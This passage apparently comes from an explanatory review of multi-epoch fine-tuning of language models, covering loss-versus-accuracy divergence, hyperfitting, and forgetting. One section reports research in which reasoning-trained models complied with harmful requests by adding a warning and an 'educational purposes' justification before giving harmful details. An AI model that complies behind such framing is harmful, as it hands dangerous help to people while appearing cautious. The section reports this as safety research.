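The two runs with batches of 32 processed the same number of examples, counting repeats, in the same number of updates. The run that made eight passes over 2,500 examples scored higher than the run that made one pass over 20,000 on eight of the nine tests. The exception was a test of spotting false statements. On AIME 2024 the difference was 13.7 points, while the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was about 2.

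The largest run did best on the four tests in the table, which Ren and colleagues attribute to its more varied data. But it also processed eight times as many examples in total as either of the others, so the extra computation may partly explain its better results.

Comparing the two tables also suggests that repetition matters more than the number of updates. After one epoch, the main run had made 80 large-batch updates and scored 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 46.1% on GPQA-Diamond. The one-epoch run with small batches made 640 updates over the same 20,000 examples and scored 48.0% and 46.8%. Eight times as many updates barely changed these two scores, although the LiveCodeBench score was 3.4 points higher. This isn't a clean test, because the batch sizes and learning-rate schedules also differ.

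### When more passes are not enough

Small models may not benefit at all. After eight epochs on the same mathematics data, Qwen3-1.7B's score on GPQA-Diamond had fallen from 14.3% to 9.4%, and its answers still averaged 28,200 tokens. In one answer, it wrote dozens of times that it should check the same three numbers, until it reached the length limit.

Ren and colleagues also trained this model on the short worked solutions alone, without the chains of thought. Its GPQA-Diamond score reached 29.0% within half an epoch and stayed between 25% and 29% for the rest of the run. The problems and final solutions were the same in both versions of the data, so the long reasoning seems to be the part that takes so long to learn. The long reasoning also makes the data useful to a stronger model. Qwen3-14B scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 when trained with it, but only 17.0% when trained on the short solutions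 alone.

Extra training can't make up for less useful reasoning either. For *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), Li, Xi and colleagues collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with correct final answers. Models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a lower training loss but did worse on new problems than models trained on the gpt-oss-120b solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 49.5% over five tests when trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and 54.6% when trained on the gpt-oss-120b solutions.

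Li and colleagues tested whether the weaker models had trained too little or had too few tokens to finish their answers. A clear gap remained when they extended training from 1,500 to 4,500 steps, and also when they raised the answer limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions often jumped to an alternative idea without following it through, and the models trained on them learned to do the same. Removing the solutions with the most frequent jumps raised the average score by up to 3.6 points.

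### Conclusions drawn after one epoch

A study that fine-tunes on long reasoning for one epoch and finds little improvement outside the training subject may have stopped training too early. Ren and colleagues raise this objection to work by Huan and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on mathematics transferred poorly to other tasks. In a one-epoch replication with Qwen3-14B-Base, the AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but GPQA-Diamond rose by less than 3 points and IFEval fell by almost 10. A lower learning rate made the results outside mathematics worse. After eight epochs, the same model had improved on all of these tests.

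The objection applies less directly to the best-known claim in this debate. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards success. In one task, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these new values. In a second task, navigating a city, the available directions changed from compass points to left and right.

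Chu and colleagues trained for more than one epoch. They started supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and increased the training computation. In the text-only versions, further supervised fine-tuning lowered success on the changed card game from 11.5% to 3.4%, and the accuracy of individual navigation steps from 80.8% to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning raised them to 15.0% and 91.8%. Longer supervised training made the problem worse, so undertraining is not an obvious explanation.

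However, the training answers were short and contained no long reasoning, and Ren and colleagues argue that this limits what can be concluded from the result about reasoning data. When they trained Qwen3-14B on long solutions to Countdown, a similar arithmetic game, its score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench. Skills from a narrow game can evidently carry over to other subjects when the training answers include the reasoning. But this experiment did not change the rules of the game, so it doesn't refute Chu and colleagues' finding. Repeating their card experiment with long reasoning data and many epochs would be a more direct test.

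Jin and colleagues (2025) found that performance on unfamiliar tasks first rose and then fell, the reverse of the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues observed. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who cite the study in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, suggest that the choice of test tasks may explain the difference.

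## How can the loss get worse while the answers get better?

Further training can raise the validation loss while improving the written answers, because loss and task performance measure different things. This can happen in at least three ways. A few confident mistakes can raise the loss more than many small improvements lower it. The loss also measures how well the model predicts one reference answer, when other answers may be just as good. Finally, the loss is calculated with the correct earlier text supplied, but the model has to continue from its own text when it writes an answer. All three can occur in the same run, and the task results described so far don't show how much each contributes.

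### A few confident mistakes

Suppose a model answers four questions with two options each, and always picks the option to which it gives a higher probability. The table shows the probability it gives to the right option at an early and a late checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.65 |
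| Late | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 75% | 0.99 |

The late checkpoint gets the third question right, so accuracy rises. The combined loss on the first three questions falls by 1.76, but the loss on the fourth rises by 3.11, so the total loss rises. For accuracy, the fourth question counts as one mistake at both checkpoints, however confident the model is in its wrong answer.

This happens because the loss on a question can't go below zero but has no upper limit. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.98 to 0.999 reduces the loss by 0.02, whereas lowering it from 0.02 to 0.001 increases the loss by 3.0. Once a model is confident about most answers, its remaining errors account for most of the average loss.

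The late checkpoint is better for someone who only needs the answers, but someone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check would miss the mistake on the fourth question.

Adjusting the model's confidence after training can separate the two kinds of change. A language model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before this conversion makes the probabilities more even if the number is above 1 and more extreme if it is below 1. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

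For the late checkpoint, a temperature of about 3.5 gives the lowest loss on these four questions. It changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and lowers the loss from 0.99 to 0.56. The best temperature for the early checkpoint lowers its loss only from 0.65 to 0.64. After the adjustment, the late checkpoint has both the lower loss and the higher accuracy.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a general version of this split. They write the loss of a classifier as

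$$L = K + R$$

where $K$ is the calibration error, the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and $R$ is the refinement error, the part that would remain. Temperature scaling gives a practical estimate of both. In the example, $R$ falls from 0.64 to 0.56 while $K$ rises from 0.01 to 0.43. Berta and colleagues found that the two parts reached their minima at different epochs when they trained an image classifier. The epoch with the lowest total loss was therefore a compromise, and the best epoch for neither part.

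In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that image classifiers' confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On a dataset where about 40% of the labels were wrong, the best temperature rose from epoch to epoch, a sign of growing overconfidence. Refitting the temperature made the loss and error curves move together again. They also fine-tuned a language model to follow instructions and compared choosing checkpoints before and after a set of adjustments, which included refitting the temperature, averaging the weights of several checkpoints and combining several models. Choosing afterwards gave more than 1.5 times the improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but because the adjustments were applied together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

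*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) provides more direct evidence that fine-tuning makes language models overconfident. It tracked the average log-probability of individual outputs during supervised fine-tuning. This score often rose from epoch to epoch, and among the outputs where it rose, quality often fell. Confidence and quality still moved in the same direction for most outputs, but five of the models, including Llama-3.1 and two Gemma models, tended towards overconfidence.

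### Why confidence keeps growing

Minimising the training loss can continue to raise the model's confidence even after the model gets every training example right. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this for linear classifiers, which are simple enough to analyse completely.

A linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ gives an example $\mathbf{x}$ the score $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ and predicts the class from the score's sign. Multiplying the score by the true label, +1 or −1, gives a number $u$ that is positive when the prediction is right. The loss on the example is $\log(1+e^{-u})$.

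Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. With such weights, every $u$ is positive. Doubling the weights doubles every $u$ and lowers every training loss, although no prediction changes. No finite set of weights can therefore minimise the loss, and gradient descent makes them grow forever. Soudry and colleagues showed that after $t$ steps they are

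$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ is a remainder that becomes negligible in comparison. The direction $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ corresponds to the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap between itself and the nearest training examples.

The direction of the weights determines which side of the boundary an example falls on, and hence the error, while their length determines how confident the classifier is. The distance between this direction and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ shrinks roughly like $1/\log t$, much more slowly than the training loss, which shrinks like $1/t$. The boundary can therefore still be improving when the training loss is already tiny.

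Now take a held-out example on the wrong side of the final boundary, where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ gives it $u = -a$ for some positive $a$. Because the weights grow like $\log t$, its loss is approximately

$$\log(1+e^{a\log t}) = \log(1+t^a) \approx a\log t$$

so each doubling of the number of steps adds about $0.69a$. A single such example in the validation set is enough to make the total validation loss grow at least logarithmically in the long run, even if the error rate on the rest keeps falling.

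Soudry and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much more complicated model, a convolutional network trained on small images at a constant learning rate.

| Epoch | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

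Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the loss more than doubled while the error fell by over a quarter, and the norm of the last layer's weights roughly doubled.

The theory applies only loosely to fine-tuning. Its main proof covers plain gradient descent on linear models, and Soudry and colleagues show that Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, can converge to a different boundary. A wider margin also doesn't guarantee fewer errors on new data.

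The timing also differs. The theory describes what happens after a model has fitted all its training data. In the fine-tuning experiments, validation loss often started rising after one or two epochs, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that reasoning scores stopped improving at about the point of memorisation. Most of the late gains therefore seem to come before the stage the theory describes. The theory proves that loss can rise while error falls in a very simple model, but it doesn't establish that the same process causes late gains in language models.

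### One reference among many good answers

In the four-question example, the late model's confident answer to the last question was wrong. With free-form text, a confident answer can raise the loss even when it is right, because the reference answer may use different words.

Suppose an answer can begin equally well in two ways, and half of the reference answers use each. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that choice. If further training raises the probability of one opening to 0.95, the loss is 0.05 when the reference uses that opening and 3.00 when it uses the other. The average loss is then 1.52, more than twice as high, although the model's answers are no worse.

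In general, if people choose among the possible continuations with probabilities $q$ and the model gives them probabilities $p$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log p(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied people's choices are and doesn't depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the model reproduces the exact proportions in which people choose. But to write a good answer, the model only needs to pick one acceptable continuation. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer continuations predicts the proportions less accurately, which may matter little for the task.

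*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the predictions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, before and after heavy fine-tuning, on the phrase "press coverage of Manchester City" from the validation text. After "Manchester", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. The fine-tuned model gave "United" 92.8% and "City" 2.0%. The loss on "City" therefore rose from 1.56 to 3.91, though "United" would also have been a sensible continuation.

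The same thing can happen to an agent. For example, an agent looking for a plate can search two cabinets in either order, but a demonstration records only one.

This variety acts like noise in the labels. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that a network can keep learning general patterns from clean examples while it memorises the quirks of mislabelled ones. In their image experiments, the mismatch between loss and error grew with the share of wrong labels. They count next-token prediction as a noisy task, even when the data contains no mistakes.

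If the loss rose only because of wording, the task score would stay the same. For the score to improve, the model must also get better at the choices that affect the score, and that improvement must lower the loss by less than the wording raises it.

### Correct text and the model's own text

An improvement that matters for long answers can barely change the average loss. The loss is computed with teacher forcing, so a bad token doesn't affect the ones after it, but during generation it can ruin the whole answer.

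Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and at each position the model has a 1% chance of sampling a token that makes the solution wrong beyond repair. The model will produce a correct solution 13% of the time, because $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. If further training cuts the chance to 0.1%, the success rate rises to 82%, but the loss at each position falls only from 0.010 to 0.001.

Now suppose that the same training also makes the model assign more probability to one wording at two positions where the reference uses another, equally acceptable one. If the probability of the reference token falls from 0.5 to 0.05 at both positions, the average loss over the 200 tokens increases by about 0.023. Overall, the loss rises by about 0.014 while the success rate goes from 13% to 82%. These figures only illustrate the scale of the effect, because real errors are not independent and models can sometimes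 correct them. But they show how a few tokens that matter little to the task can raise the average loss even when the model has become much better at predicting the tokens that determine success.

For agents, the earlier text also includes the results of the agent's own actions. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the validation loss is measured on the situations in the expert's recordings. A trained agent that opens the wrong cabinet may be in a situation that those recordings don't include, and the loss doesn't directly measure whether it will recover. A later checkpoint could be better at recovering without having a lower loss, but it could also be worse. The difference between the recorded situations and the agent's own explains why the loss can be a poor guide, but doesn't predict a late gain.

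### Right and wrong options move apart

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how a model can get better at distinguishing between answers while its loss rises. The paper is mainly about diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in any order, but this measurement comes from an ordinary left-to-right language model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it from scratch for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens.

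The model was tested on multiple-choice questions throughout training. For each question, the program computed the negative log-probability of each option's text and picked the option with the lowest value. After the model began to overfit, this value rose for both right and wrong options, but faster for the wrong ones. The average gap therefore kept widening, and benchmark scores could continue to improve.

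Suppose, with invented numbers, that the validation loss rises from 3.0 to 3.5 on the right option and from 2.9 to 4.0 on the wrong one. Both options have become less probable, but the model now picks the right one, which it didn't before, because that option now has the lower loss.

The average gap can widen without the model answering more questions correctly. The gap may have grown mostly on questions the model already got right, and greater confidence alone can widen a gap without changing the order of the options. The benchmark scores are therefore the more important evidence, and the gap helps explain them.

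Multiple-choice tests also don't require the model to generate text, because the program supplies every option. Ni and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens when a model writes, since overconfidence about tokens that don't matter should do little harm. When they trained models repeatedly on Python code, validation loss began rising early and coding scores typically declined later, which fits the hypothesis.

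In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret such a loss curve very differently. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 16 and then rose continuously to epoch 100, so they concluded that the later epochs were counterproductive. But they relied mainly on validation loss, because benchmark scores are noisy for a model that small. The rising loss shows that the model became worse at predicting held-out text, but not whether it also became worse at other tasks.

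### Hyperfitting

Carlsson and colleagues deliberately overfitted language models, which they call hyperfitting. They trained all the weights of several pretrained models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, for 20 epochs, or 5,000 updates, with a small learning rate and no weight decay. By the end, the training loss was close to zero. Validation loss never improved, so a patience rule would have stopped training almost immediately.

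They then tested how well the models continued 300 passages from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Each model received the first 32 tokens and generated the rest by greedy decoding. Paid English speakers compared each continuation with the original. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the speakers preferred the model's continuation or judged it equally good, for texts of 256 tokens. It also gives the model's perplexity on the 32-token openings.

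| Model | Rating before | Rating after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 4.9 | 34.4 | 245 | 467 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 17.1 | 45.2 | 34 | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 25.6 | 42.9 | 36 | 389 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 34.4 | 52.4 | 29 | 255 |

Every model improved, and TinyLlama caught up with an original model more than sixty times its size. The improvement didn't come from copying the training passages, since fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with them. The ratings also barely changed when Carlsson and colleagues blocked the models from copying longer sequences.

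The gains are large partly because the original models do so badly with greedy decoding, where they tend to repeat a phrase or sentence until the text ends. Sampling makes such loops less likely, and with it the original 8-billion-parameter Llama already scored 38.5%. Hyperfitting raised that to 42.9%, a much smaller improvement than with greedy decoding, where the original model scored 25.6%. DeepSeek's score with sampling rose from 35.6% to 45.2%.

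The original models predict the next token of human-written text much better than the hyperfitted ones do. These loops appear only when a model has to continue from text it has just written.

Carlsson and colleagues consider hyperfitting distinct from grokking, partly because the improvement from hyperfitting begins within a few epochs. In grokking, test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training data.

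### Sharper predictions or a different order?

Hyperfitted models are extremely confident. On the full test passages, the average probability of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's top token rose from 48% to 74%. Lowering the temperature would also raise this probability, but it can't explain the better texts, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and changing the temperature doesn't change which token that is.

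Suppose the three most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first would continue a loop. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would change these to about 0.62, 0.32 and 0.06, but greedy decoding would still pick the first token. The output would leave the loop only if the model gave another token the highest probability.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested both possibilities with TinyLlama. They trained it for up to 260 epochs on 2,000 examples, then looked for a temperature that would make the original model as confident as the trained one. They measured confidence by the average entropy of the predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. The matching temperature was about 0.59.

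Lexical diversity was measured as the number of different tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens. The original model scored 0.400 at its usual temperature and 0.397 at the matched temperature, while the hyperfitted model scored 0.684. The share of repeated two-token sequences was 60% for the original model at the matched temperature and 14% for the hyperfitted model. The original model's two diversity scores are almost identical, which suggests that the program used greedy decoding throughout. If it did, changing the temperature could hardly have affected the results, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token and temperature doesn't change which token that is.

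In a sample of 256 generation steps, the hyperfitted model chose the original model's top-ranked token 60.9% of the time, a token the original had ranked second to tenth 26.2% of the time, and a lower-ranked token 12.9% of the time. Li and colleagues also tried adding a fixed bonus to the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most. Even a tiny bonus made the repetition slightly worse, so the model must have learned to promote different tokens in different contexts.

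Carlsson and colleagues suggest that low training loss itself encourages better rankings. If a model gives the correct training token a probability of 0.3, one or two worse tokens may rank above it, but none can if the probability is 0.95. Training to near-zero loss forces the correct token to the top almost everywhere in the training data, and this may partly carry over to new text. They call this "top-rank encouragement" and present it as a hypothesis. It would fit the reasoning results of Kopiczko and colleagues, though neither paper tests that connection.

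If the evaluation uses greedy decoding, a late gain requires reordering, because the scores can change only if at least one top-ranked token changes. If it uses sampling, sharpening alone can help, because the model picks fewer unlikely tokens. Lowering the temperature at the loss minimum could then achieve some of the late gain without further training. Comparing greedy scores at the loss minimum and the later checkpoint would show how much of the gain remains without the effect of sharpening.

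However, less repetitive text can still be inaccurate, and even a random list of words would have very high lexical diversity. In one example from Carlsson and colleagues, the original Llama 3.1 model kept repeating a sentence about a cricketer's first-class matches. The hyperfitted version avoided the repetition but generated a false claim that he played one-day internationals in 1950, about two decades before the first one was played.

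Li and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity measures don't capture coherence or factual accuracy. They also used MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts resemble human writing. Greedy decoding scored about 0.01 before hyperfitting and 0.83 after, compared with 0.68 for a good sampling method. This suggests that the texts became more natural as well as more varied, but MAUVE doesn't measure their factual accuracy.

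The effect also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, hyperfitting all the weights raised lexical diversity only from 0.315 to 0.434 and left the share of repeated two-token sequences almost unchanged, at about 65%. Training the same model with LoRA raised diversity to 0.575 and lowered the share of repeated sequences to 25%.

Hyperfitting is strong evidence that people can prefer text from a model with a much higher loss. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for agents and mathematics, where success depends on particular actions or answers rather than on avoiding dull repetition.

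### When a lower loss does mean better answers

Under some conditions, validation loss is a good guide to task performance. O'Neill and colleagues compared it with judged quality across 220 one-epoch runs on their four business tasks. The runs used the same two 8-billion-parameter models and both training methods, with varying learning rates and batch sizes. Each fine-tuned model answered 200 held-out examples from its own task, and a language-model judge scored its answers.

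They measured the agreement with a rank correlation. A value of −1 would mean that ordering the runs from lowest to highest loss also ordered them from highest to lowest score, while 0 would mean no relationship. For each combination of model and training method, they put the losses and scores on a common scale and pooled the four tasks. The correlation ranged from −0.38 for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for the same model with LoRA. When they looked at each task separately, lower loss went with higher quality in 14 of 16 cases. The two exceptions had only eight runs each, with very similar losses.

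The comparison excludes four runs at a high learning rate whose models wrote without stopping, so it doesn't show whether the loss would have revealed those failures. A correlation can also be strong mainly because poor runs have a higher loss than adequate ones, so the run with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the best of several good runs.

Lower loss went with higher quality within each model family, but not always between families. Before fine-tuning, Llama had a lower loss than Qwen at a similar size on some tasks, but the judges gave it lower scores. Comparing losses can also mislead when models are trained on different data. When Ni and colleagues pretrained models on text of low, medium and high quality, the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss, although better text generally improved the benchmark scores.

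O'Neill and colleagues found that loss ranked learning rates and batch sizes fairly well, yet in their longer runs the loss rose after about two epochs while the judged score did not fall. The split between calibration error $K$ and refinement error $R$ may explain this. If several runs have a similar calibration error, the one with the lowest total loss also has the lowest refinement error. Calibration error is plausibly similar across one-epoch runs on the same data, because the model sees each example only once and has little chance to memorise it and become overconfident. A learning rate that is too low leaves the model undertrained, and one that is too high disrupts training, so both would tend to raise the loss and worsen the answers.

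The two parts of the loss can move in opposite directions across epochs. The model may keep learning which answers are better, which lowers $R$, while repetition makes it more confident in its mistakes and its preferred wordings, which raises $K$. If $K$ rises faster than $R$ falls, the later checkpoint has a higher total loss even though it gives better answers. The HotpotQA runs are consistent with this explanation, since their loss jumped each time the model began another pass over the same demonstrations.

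This explanation is an inference, because O'Neill and colleagues did not measure calibration error, but it can be tested. A higher learning rate usually makes a model memorise its data in fewer passes, so after eight epochs, runs with different learning rates should differ in overconfidence. If the explanation is right, validation loss should rank those learning rates less reliably after eight epochs than after one.

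## What does longer training cost, and when does it stop helping?

A model's score on its target task can hold steady or rise while its other abilities decline. A developer who tests each checkpoint only on the target task will miss the decline. How much the model loses depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate, the model's earlier training and the kind of answers in the fine-tuning data.

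### Instruction-following

O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models for four business tasks, then ran them on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. A prompt counted as passed only if the model obeyed every instruction in it. For Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on the support task, the pass rate fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered the scores by similar amounts. On the extraction tasks, the scores were already low and stayed flat.

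In the support runs, most of the loss came with longer training. An untuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78, the two-epoch run scored only about 0.05 lower, and the eight-epoch run lost a further 0.39. These results don't fit the summary by O'Neill and colleagues, who cite the untuned model's score and attribute most of the damage to fine-tuning of any length.

In their follow-up with 10,000 and 15,000 examples, the pass rate was lower after four epochs than after one in ten of twelve comparisons, by 0.15 on average. Each score comes from just 50 prompts, so individual results are noisy, but the direction is fairly consistent.

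Eight epochs of training on one business task also lowered the models' average score on every other task, by between 0.05 and 0.44 compared with the untuned models. The largest loss was on the leasing task, where the untuned models already did well, so their scores had the most room to fall. This comparison covers only the longest runs, so it doesn't show how much of the loss the later epochs caused.

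A high learning rate late in training may cause part of the erosion. O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-epoch run, Qwen3-8B on the support task, with a constant rate instead of a decaying one. The validation loss was almost the same (0.13 with the constant rate and 0.14 with the decaying one), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39, and the task score was also lower. The size of the difference is uncertain because this is a single pair of runs, but it shows that two models with nearly equal loss can differ greatly in what they have retained.

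Instruction-following improved with longer training in Ren and colleagues' main experiment, where the IFEval score dipped in the first epoch but ended above its starting point. The starting models probably explain much of the difference from O'Neill and colleagues' results. Ren and colleagues chose models that had only been pretrained, and their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began at 54.8% on a more lenient version of the score. The 0.78 that O'Neill and colleagues report suggests that their models had already learned to follow instructions. A model that has already learned this skill can forget it, whereas one that has only been pretrained may still be learning it from the fine-tuning data.

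### Ten epochs of mathematics

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics problems and solutions, then compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10, which were almost equally accurate on the main test. Many of the training problems were variations on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, so the researchers treated the GSM8K test set as familiar material.

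Perplexity on the GSM8K reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10, yet accuracy was slightly higher. The paper calls this state over-memorisation. The table shows the other changes.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
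| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Index of lexical diversity | 47.7 | 37.7 |

The accuracy losses are small. For the second row, Ruan and colleagues added one of four harmless openings, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." The later checkpoint scored one or two points lower with each of the four.

Much of the fall on the less familiar tests comes from one of them, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which accuracy dropped from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so both checkpoints must often have failed to give a usable answer. Without that test, the average falls by only about 1.2 points. However, when Ruan and colleagues compared all ten epochs, average accuracy on the less familiar tests was highest after epoch 1, rather than epoch 3, and was 3.4 points lower by epoch 9. Over the same period, accuracy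 on the familiar tests rose by 1.8 points.

The loss of diversity is larger and also appeared in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It matters when generating several answers and keeping the best. With three or more attempts per question, the epoch 3 checkpoint was more likely to produce at least one correct answer. It also did better when a separate model picked the answer to keep. Sampling at higher temperatures did not close that gap.

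Longer training also made it easier to tell which examples were in the training set. An attacker can guess this by checking which examples have an unusually low loss. Given one training example and one unseen example, this method picked out the training example 58.5% of the time at epoch 3 and 72.2% at epoch 10, compared with 50% for random guessing. A company that fine-tunes on confidential customer records would care about this even if the model's answers were no worse.

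The learning rate declined steadily to zero over the ten epochs. The later checkpoint was trained through the full decay, so a sustained high rate can't explain its weaknesses.

Ruan and colleagues also tried multiplying each token's loss by one minus the probability that the model already gave to that token, so a token with a probability of 0.95 counted only a twentieth as much. After ten epochs, GSM8K accuracy was again 76.4%, but average accuracy on the less familiar tests was 60.9%, and perplexity was less than half that of ordinary training. The chance of finding a correct answer among several attempts also rose between epochs 3 and 10 instead of falling. This suggests that much of the harm from longer training comes from making confident predictions even more confident, and that repeated passes need not do the same damage.

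### Refusals after reasoning training

Training on mathematics can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% after eight epochs of training on long mathematical reasoning. Two other models, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base, also became much less safe.

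The chains of thought seem to matter more than the mathematics. Ren and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model for eight epochs on the same problems and final solutions, but without the chains of thought. The success rate was 23.3%. With 300 requests, that is too close to 20.0% to be a clear change.

After training on long reasoning, the model's output often began with a warning, then gave a justification such as "for educational purposes", and ended with the harmful details. Ren and colleagues searched for phrases of this kind and found the pattern in 67.3% of answers, compared with 6.3% before training. Across the checkpoints of the run, the frequency of the pattern and the rate of successful attacks rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. However, the model trained without chains of thought also showed the pattern in 31.0% of its answers and was hardly less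 safe than the original, so the phrases alone evidently do not lead to compliance.

Ren and colleagues measured safety throughout training. The success rate averaged 44.8% across the checkpoints and was 53.7% at the final one, so the final model was less safe than a typical earlier checkpoint. Safety may not have declined steadily with every epoch, because an early jump to nearly 50% followed by a plateau would give a similar average. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because the average was only 24.7% in an equally long run without chains of thought.

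These results come from pretrained models that had not been through a developer's later safety fine-tuning. A model with stronger refusals might lose them more slowly, or might show a larger drop. The test also covers only responses to harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether a model would start to behave harmfully without one.

### A stress test of four schedules

Even without side effects, the benefit of more epochs eventually runs out. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 general instructions and compared its answers with another model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. Perplexity was lowest after one epoch, when the win rate was 5.9%. The win rate reached 11.6% by epoch 6, but was 10.8% at epoch 10.

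Ren and colleagues looked for this limit by training Qwen3-14B-Base on long reasoning data under four schedules. The schedules differed in the peak learning rate, the number of epochs, and whether the learning rate decayed or stayed constant after warm-up. The table gives the final checkpoints' scores in per cent. MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME.

| Peak learning rate | After warm-up | Epochs | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
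|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0 | 77.8 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Decaying | 8 | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Decaying | 16 | 95.5 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Constant | 16 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| $10^{-4}$ | Constant | 16 | 90.7 | 37.0 | 49.7 | 30.9 | 49.5 |

With a decaying learning rate, doubling the training from 8 to 16 epochs made little difference. Scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench rose by about 3 points, IFEval fell by about 3, and GPQA-Diamond did not change. Ren and colleagues repeated only the eight-epoch schedule with several seeds, so differences of this size may be noise. Most of the benefit had evidently arrived by epoch 8, and the additional training did no clear harm.

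At the constant learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, IFEval fell from 67.0% after ten epochs to 60.9% after sixteen, while the mathematics and science scores held up. Instruction-following also declined at a constant rate in the single run by O'Neill and colleagues, but by much more.

Clear overfitting appeared only when the constant learning rate was doubled. The AIME score then peaked at 56.7% after four epochs and fell by almost 20 points. By the end, the model was worse at programming and instruction-following than before fine-tuning. Its average GPQA answer had also grown from 11,200 tokens at epoch 4 to 16,500, whereas answers in the other runs got shorter as the model improved. The decline was uneven, with the GPQA-Diamond score at 42.3% after twelve epochs and back at 57.2% after fourteen.

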